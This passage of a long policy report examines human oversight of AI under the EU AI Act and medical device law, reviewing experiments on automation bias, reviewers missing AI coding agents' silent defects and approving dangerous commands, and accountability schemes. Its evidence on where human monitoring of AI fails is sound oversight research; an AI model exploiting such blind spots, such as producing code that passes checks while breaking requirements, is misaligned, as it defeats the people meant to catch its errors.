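| Disregarding or stopping the system | No general duty; it depends on the device's risks | The provider must make both possible, as appropriate and proportionate |
| The hospital's staff | The maker takes account of their training and experience | The hospital must assign competent overseers with authority and support |

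If the Commission uses its power to lift AI Act requirements that device law already covers, its case will be strongest on user error, where the MDR requires more than Article 14 does. Its case will be weaker on the ability to override or stop a system. The power doesn't cover the hospital's duty in the bottom row of the table, because that duty comes from Article 26.

### The proposed reform of device law

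A separate reform could still take devices out of Article 14. On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR and the regulation on laboratory tests. An evaluation had found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. The proposal would also move both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*). Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws.

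According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would instead update the technical requirements in device law, taking the AI Act into account. Makers would then follow a single set of rules. The Commission would decide whether those rules include a power to override or stop a system.

The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee had largely kept the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. The Council adopted its negotiating position on December 8. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, welcomed some of that position but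 warned that it would weaken independent checks and safety requirements for AI. Some of the association's members earn fees from assessing devices, so they have an interest in keeping those checks, but they also know better than most what the checks find. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text.

The move to Section B would probably change less for makers than for hospitals. The MDR already requires makers to design against use error, and the Commission could also require them to include an override. But the MDR applies mostly to makers and sellers, and it places no general duty on hospitals to give the person overseeing an AI device enough training, authority and support. The AI Act does impose that duty, but as the Act stands, the move would remove it for these devices, along with Article 14. The maker would still have to design the software for a competent radiologist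 with time to look at the scan, but neither law would require the hospital to provide such a radiologist.

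## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A human step or a power to intervene can correct a system's errors only if the reviewer notices them. Two rates describe how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones. Her detection rate is the share of the system's errors that she notices, and her false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she reverses, so both are zero if she approves everything.

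### Clinicians shown wrong advice

In a randomised crossover experiment run by Peking University Third Hospital, automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the mistakes that clinicians made with AI help. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a ruptured ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and its confidence level on the screen and once without, two weeks apart. The researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

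Clinicians made 8,000 readings with AI help, and 290 were wrong. Without it, the same clinicians made more than 1,000 mistakes. In 132 of the 290 wrong readings (45.5 percent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. Those 132 cases are 1.7 percent of all readings made with AI help. The 45.5 percent is a share of the mistakes that remained, not of the AI's errors. It can rise even as clinicians improve, because an AI that prevents most of their ordinary mistakes leaves mainly the ones it causes.

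The researchers' breakdown of the readings shows more directly what happened when the AI was wrong.

| Share of readings that were correct | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 scans | 87% | 96% |
| About 182 scans that the AI read correctly | 88% | 99% |
| About 18 scans that the AI misread | 77% | 67% |

When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, clinicians still read two scans in three correctly, which is roughly the rate at which they caught its errors. They would have done better on those scans without the AI. The net harm was smaller than the 132 cases of apparent harm suggest, because in about 64 readings, clinicians who had misread a scan by themselves got it right despite the AI's wrong advice. Some of the 132 were probably ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

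The experiment is also good evidence for human review. The AI alone was right on about 91 percent of the scans, so clinicians who used it did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. They overrode fewer than 1 percent of its correct diagnoses. But they were poor judges of their own reliance on it. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them.

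Reviewers make more mistakes when the AI's advice is worse. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent. Adding the model's explanations barely helped, and accuracy still fell by about nine points. With a sound model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points.

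Expertise only partly protects reviewers from AI errors. Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The least experienced radiologists graded about 20 percent of those 12 correctly, and the most experienced about 46 percent. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded around 80 percent correctly. Wrong advice could seriously impair radiologists "at every level of expertise", according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

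These three experiments date from 2023 and involved single-purpose image models or staged suggestions. Their figures don't show how often a current system is wrong, or how persuasive its mistakes are.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to prevent harm to fundamental rights as well as plain mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, and each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers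 paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which system they had, and warned the "generic" group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

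The professionals followed the fair and generic AI systems equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still showed a nationality bias. With the generic AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Human oversight therefore didn't stop the system from discriminating, even though the overseers knew it might.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more when its grades matched those preferences. The Commission's own summary,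 EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

The task was hard, as real oversight often is, because discrimination is difficult to see in a single decision. A man recommended for a job may simply be better at it. Discrimination becomes visible only across many decisions, and each professional saw 12. The generic AI also predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, so the pay scheme gave people a reason to follow it. Employers create much the same incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Reviewers are more likely to find this kind of error by checking a month's decisions for differences between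 groups than by approving decisions one at a time.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Most companies that test an AI assistant compare people who use it with people who don't. That comparison can't show whether the human contributes anything. Accuracy justifies requiring a human step only if the person and the system together also do better than the system alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing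 the AI's output, which is close to what many oversight rules require.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two tasks illustrate this well because they had the same interface and equally accurate AI.

| Share of answers that were correct | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
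|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People reviewing the AI's answers made a net loss of four correct answers per hundred on the hotel reviews, because they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but a net gain of 17 per hundred on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. If so, a required human step will tend to reduce accuracy as AI systems become better at the task than their reviewers, unless the reviewers' role changes.

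The 2024 analysis covered mostly older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Among the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The two analyses' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown, but there is no sign that generative AI has removed it. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

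The newer analysis has more encouraging results on how to organise the work. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are correlations across experiments that also differ in other ways.

Most experiments count a small error and a catastrophic one equally, so their averages don't show whether a reviewer is worth having. A reviewer might reverse a few good decisions a week and still be valuable if she stops one that would have caused a death.

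### When the human adds something

A person who can question the AI seems to contribute more than one who only receives its answer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16.

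People using the AI improved even on questions that it couldn't answer by itself, so they didn't improve just by copying its answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 8.6 percent of tasks with GPT-4o and 12.3 percent with Llama, but they switched from wrong to right at least twice as often.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people answered alone or received an AI's advice with explanations, but could not reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. The two experiments used different questions and different people, so conversation may not explain all of the difference in results. The models are also more than two years old, and a person may add less to a current one. But most approval screens resemble the older experiment, because the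 reviewer can't question the AI. A recruiter, for example, may see only a score of 38 and a "confirm" button.

Working well with AI was partly a separate skill. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had did better when working with it, but were no better at answering alone. An employer's best recruiter may therefore not be the best person to oversee its hiring tool.

The clearest reason to keep a human is that she knows something the system doesn't. In one experiment, researchers varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own observations. The researchers concluded that,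 unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

This supports a human step only if the reviewer receives information the AI did not have. For example, a loan officer may learn something the score left out by phoning an applicant about a gap in her income, but not by reviewing only the fields used to calculate the score.

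### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one request. If it takes one every five seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to check each, reviewing an hour's work would take four hours. To keep pace, the reviewer could check only a quarter of the actions, or approve them all with a quarter of the attention they need. Each action also comes with other material to review, which Mitchell and colleagues list as the agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other software, all appearing faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

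Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of approval prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

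Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people performed poorly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Developers may be more careful with their own work, though the company's usage data suggest that few read every prompt. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of those commands are presumably harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. Many of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans, yet they show that people do object when they have a whole plan to consider.

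Less obvious errors are hard to find even with plenty of time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code with a fault that made the supplied checks fail for two, and code that passed the checks but broke a requirement for the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants still found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects that the checks missed, or 39 percent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

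A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check an agent that browses the web for them. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. People and agent together got this wrong in ten of 12 attempts, although the screen listed every step. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, though a modest gain could have gone undetected with only 12 people. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers also noticed that people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's reasonable-looking process,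 which suggests that a log of sensible steps can reassure reviewers without helping them find errors.

All these people were checking work set by someone else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight relies on artificial verification tasks like these. At work, a developer knows what the program is for, can ask a colleague and may discover a fault a week later when a customer complains, but she also has deadlines and other work. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The code with silent defects passed its tests, so the second assumption would lead a reviewer to accept it.

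### What makes review better or worse

The experiments differ greatly in how often the AI was wrong.

| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Errors people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | About 9% of scans | 67% |
| Mammograms with staged advice | 30% of the main set | About 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Coding, silent defects only | A third of tasks, with obvious faults in another third | 39% |
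| Dangerous commands | Once in a session with many prompts | 14% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to isolate the effect of the error rate, but other research suggests that rare errors are harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who reviews a very accurate system will probably also miss a larger share of its errors, though the system will make fewer of them.

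A recent failure can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an organisation could keep reviewers alert by regularly planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

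Review time also matters, although its effect is hard to measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect. The clinicians who read knee scans cut their average time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds when they had AI help. An organisation that buys an AI tool to save time will be tempted to spend less time on checking.

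Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's should make their judgment more independent, since people are more inclined to agree with an AI that answers first. But reviewers may then defend their first answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The method can therefore raise both the detection rate and the false override rate. It also takes as much time as doing the work without AI, so it suits a doctor reading one difficult scan better than a developer who faces 200 prompts a day.

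Another approach is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead. The knee scan researchers identified a range of uncertain AI results that misled clinicians more often than they helped. They estimated that withholding those results would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent. They calculated this by substituting the answers that the same people had given without AI, and did not test it on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explored a similar approach for predictions that may be less accurate for certain groups of patients. Suppression divides the work, because the clinician decides the uncertain cases alone. It works only if someone can identify doubtful outputs in advance, and it doesn't protect against errors the AI makes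 with high confidence.

Skill in the underlying task helps more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners caught 17 percent, but participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28 to 51 percent. Everyone got the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Many real reviewers never learn which of their approvals were wrong, and the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment complained about this.

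### Loss of skill

If reviewers need skill in the task, using AI could make them worse at reviewing by eroding that skill. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of automated plants lose practice at the work they must take over when the automation fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, and cite studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. They worry most about beginners, who may never acquire the skills a reviewer needs.

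Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. They also didn't test whether doctors noticed the AI's mistakes, but doctors who become worse at finding growths themselves would be less likely to notice when the AI misses one.

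The effect may differ between tasks, and a doctor who loses some unaided skill may still do better overall as long as the AI is working. The loss matters most for rules that rely on her to take over or judge independently. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their expertise, but they don't test these measures. A hospital that tries them could check whether they preserve skill by having its doctors read some scans without AI every few months and comparing the results with those from before it installed the system.

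## Whether naming a responsible person prevents harm

Few of the reviewers in those experiments expected to answer for the errors they missed. Accountability rules are based on the assumptions that people who expect to answer for a result will take more care, and that they have the power to act on what they find. Psychologists have tested the first assumption, mostly on students. Whether the second holds depends on what the rule or the employer lets the named person do.

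### Experiments on accountability and automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students worked through computer-simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid prompted them when they needed to respond, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong prompt. Students made an omission error if they missed an event that the aid had not flagged, and a commission error if they followed a prompt that the instruments contradicted.

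In this kind of task, people often miss events that an automated aid fails to flag, and they often follow its wrong prompts. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a related experiment. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of six wrong prompts, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid could be wrong.

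In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told some students beforehand that they would have to justify their performance. Students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses, but not if they expected to answer only for their speed or how well they followed the target. A hospital that questions its radiologists only about their speed shouldn't expect them to catch more of the software's mistakes.

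Imposing accountability did not work as well on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. An employer who tells someone she is accountable can't guarantee that she will feel accountable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* similarly distinguishes facing punishment from feeling responsible, and says AI can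 alter that feeling.

Later tests are few, and their results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis, 40 people played a game with an automated partner. Those who expected an interview afterwards played differently, even with no authority figure in the room. But Wilkins had told the others that nobody was collecting data, so the groups differed in more than accountability.

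The test closest to a real oversight rule found no benefit. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants and got three wrong for each job. One group read that the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. This group reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but did not check significantly more or choose better.

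Another group, warned that such systems make errors, opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with eight in the control group. The warned group did not choose better either. All the groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

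Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability may improve performance when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer for the outcome. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reached a similar conclusion about human judgment in general. They found that accountability helped most when people knew about it before forming an opinion, did not know their audience's views and expected questions about their reasoning. These findings cast doubt on rules that make people answer for results. A head of radiology would probably take more care if she expected monthly questions about how she checks the software than if she expected questions only after a missed bleed.

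Money might motivate people more than having to explain themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people hard questions about details in films and let them decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In an experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

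| Share of questions | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, no money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for help on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more questions right. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI. A doctor who fears a lawsuit could lose far more than 10 cents, but she is also much less likely to pay for any particular mistake.

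### The responsibility gap

Even someone who takes all reasonable care may be unable to prevent a harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience undermine the usual reasons for holding people responsible. A manufacturer or operator can know how an ordinary machine will behave, but may be unable, even in principle, to predict what a machine will do if it changes its own behaviour during use. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

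Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, or to blame the commander, who did not order this attack. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

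The shared argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they could have predicted and controlled it.
2. Nobody can predict and control everything that a learning machine does.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Therefore, nobody can fairly be responsible for some of the harm it does.

The first step is too strict if it requires people to predict the exact outcome. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground cannot know which child it will bite, but is plainly responsible if it bites one. The second step leaves out the control people have over whether and where to use a machine.

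### Answering for the choice to deploy

The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that whoever chose to deploy the system is responsible for that choice. Horowitz relies on this idea when he holds a commander accountable for sending out aircraft that select their own targets.

The reply works well when the people in charge could foresee the danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong, the operators lacked training, and they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The people who fielded the system could have foreseen that operators might fail to stop a mistake, even without knowing which aircraft the system would misidentify.

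An unforeseeable failure is a harder case. Suppose the hospital with the scan-ranking software has tested it on thousands of its own scans and audits it every week. An update to the scanner then changes the images in a way that no person can see and no research has linked to errors. The software starts giving low scores to scans that show bleeds, and a patient with a bleed waits four hours. The head of radiology can explain why she chose the software and show that it had shortened the average wait. It would be unfair to blame her for not predicting this error.

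But she knew that complex software can fail in ways nobody has thought of. The patient's family could fairly ask whether she had limited the damage from such a failure, for instance by requiring a doctor to look at every scan within an hour, whatever its score. If she had never considered a limit, she would be partly to blame for the four-hour wait, even though nobody could have foreseen its cause. If she had set a sensible limit and the patient had died within the hour, nobody might be to blame.

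Making the deployer responsible for the choice therefore only narrows the gap. Even when nobody deserves blame, someone can still owe the family an explanation, and the law can require a company to compensate them without proof of fault. The hospital also has a new duty, because it now knows to test the software after every scanner update.

Sparrow's objection could still hold, because neither an explanation nor compensation identifies anyone who deserves blame for the death. But medicines and bridges sometimes fail in ways nobody could have foreseen, and few people think it unethical to use them. Sparrow would need to show that killing in war demands a stricter standard. Such a standard is plausible for deliberate attacks but much less so for hospital software.

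### The moral crumple zone

Blame can fall on someone who had little control over the system. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its developers had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking during automated driving and reduced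 the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The safety board gave her distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

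Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, staying alert while a machine does nearly everything correctly. Its managers' decisions had left her as almost the only safeguard, yet she alone faced criminal charges. Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family.

An operator usually cannot change the design that makes errors likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Adding another person may not reduce the bias. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to it as people working alone.

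Operators may also feel less responsible than they should. Cummings describes a "moral buffer", in which a computer interface makes people feel distant from the consequences of their actions. Operators may also shift responsibility onto the machine, much as people in a group leave work to each other. The public could therefore blame an operator too much for an accident caused partly by her weak sense of responsibility. Punishing her more harshly would not fix the interface or her working conditions.

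### Making institutions justify the system first

Green argues that human oversight can also help a bad system get adopted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he objects that oversight policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests they often cannot. The promise of a human reviewer reassures officials and the public, so an agency may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have questioned. If the algorithm fails, the agency can blame the reviewer. In a passage quoted in *Humanwashing*, he writes that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

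Green would make the agency justify the system before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the algorithm.

Michigan's MIDAS system shows what this could achieve. Before using it to accuse people of benefit fraud, the unemployment agency would have had to check a sample of the system's findings against the facts. Because 93 percent of the fully automated findings were wrong, checking even ten cases would very probably have exposed the problem. The agency would also have had to test whether its staff could recognise false accusations, instead of assuming they could.

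Green's proposal puts responsibility on people who can pay for better staff or refuse to buy the system. It resembles the senior review of US autonomous weapons, except that Green wants the review to be public. But agencies may turn the justification into routine paperwork, and the evidence can become outdated when the software or the staff change. A long review may also keep a worse human process in place, since agencies usually don't have to prove that their existing decisions are accurate. Democratic approval is also hard to apply to a private employer that buys a hiring tool.

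### The case for naming an individual

If only the institution is responsible, everyone inside it can claim that someone else made the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Fining the institution may not solve it, because shareholders or taxpayers pay the fine. Someone who must approve a system in her own name has a personal reason to ask difficult questions before it is used, and a reason she can give her colleagues for refusing.

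British banking has had a scheme of this kind since 2016. Banks must set out each senior manager's responsibilities in a document for the regulators. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready to run the system.

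The case did not involve AI, but organisations that buy AI also rely on suppliers' assurances. Unlike Vasquez, Abarca had a senior position and could influence whether the system was ready before it went live. The regulator also judged the steps he took, rather than punishing him just because the system had failed, which fits the psychological evidence on accountability. The case shows that a rule can make someone other than the person nearest to the accident responsible, but one fine, five years later, doesn't show that the scheme prevents failures.

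### A model of promised payments

A penalty may have no effect if it is too small or if courts refuse to enforce it. Bauer models this problem for payments that a company promises in a contract, not for fines on individual overseers. The company sells work produced by AI, such as an audit, and says its experts can catch the AI's mistakes. The client cannot easily check this claim, so the company could back it by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails. Only a company with good experts could afford to make that promise, because one that was bluffing would have to pay often.

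If the work is worth *v*, the promised payment *L* must meet three conditions:

- *L* must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *θ* is the chance that the client can prove a failure. This compensates the client on average for failures it cannot prove.
- *L* cannot exceed the capital and insurance that the company has available to pay it.
- *L* cannot exceed *m* × *v*, where *m* is the highest multiple of the loss that courts are expected to enforce.

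Suppose a client could normally prove 85 percent of failures. If the tools that produce and check the work use the same underlying AI model, both may make the same mistakes, and the client will prove fewer failures. If this lowers the chance of proof by 40 percent, *θ* is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, and the company would have to promise about €196,000 for a €100,000 audit. In a country whose courts enforce only ordinary compensation, *m* is 1, so the promise cannot work.

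English courts may enforce more than the actual loss if the payment protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that they would treat keeping capable human experts as such an interest only if promises of this kind could really distinguish good companies from bluffers. But that depends on how much companies and clients expect the courts to enforce. He expresses this circular relationship as

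*m*(next) = 1 + *λ* × *F*(*m*)

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which the expected multiple is high enough to distinguish the companies, and *λ* is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. He sets *λ* at 3 for England, based on a case in which the courts upheld a default interest rate four times the standard one.

If people expect a multiple of 2, that is high enough in about 46 percent of cases, so the next value is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or about 2.4. Repeating the calculation gives 3.1 and then almost 4, where the value settles. If people expect only 1.6, the next value is about 1.2, and it then falls to 1. The dividing line is 1.77. Expectations on either side of it are self-fulfilling, so the same law could lead to generous enforcement or to none beyond compensation.

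Losing insurance could have a lasting effect. In one of Bauer's simulations, companies' available funds fall to 1.5 times the value of the work. If the shortage lasts three periods, the enforceable multiple falls towards 1 and stays there even after the insurance returns. A one-period shortage does no lasting damage. By his reading of the law, only ordinary compensation is stable in the US and Austria, so there is no higher multiple to lose.

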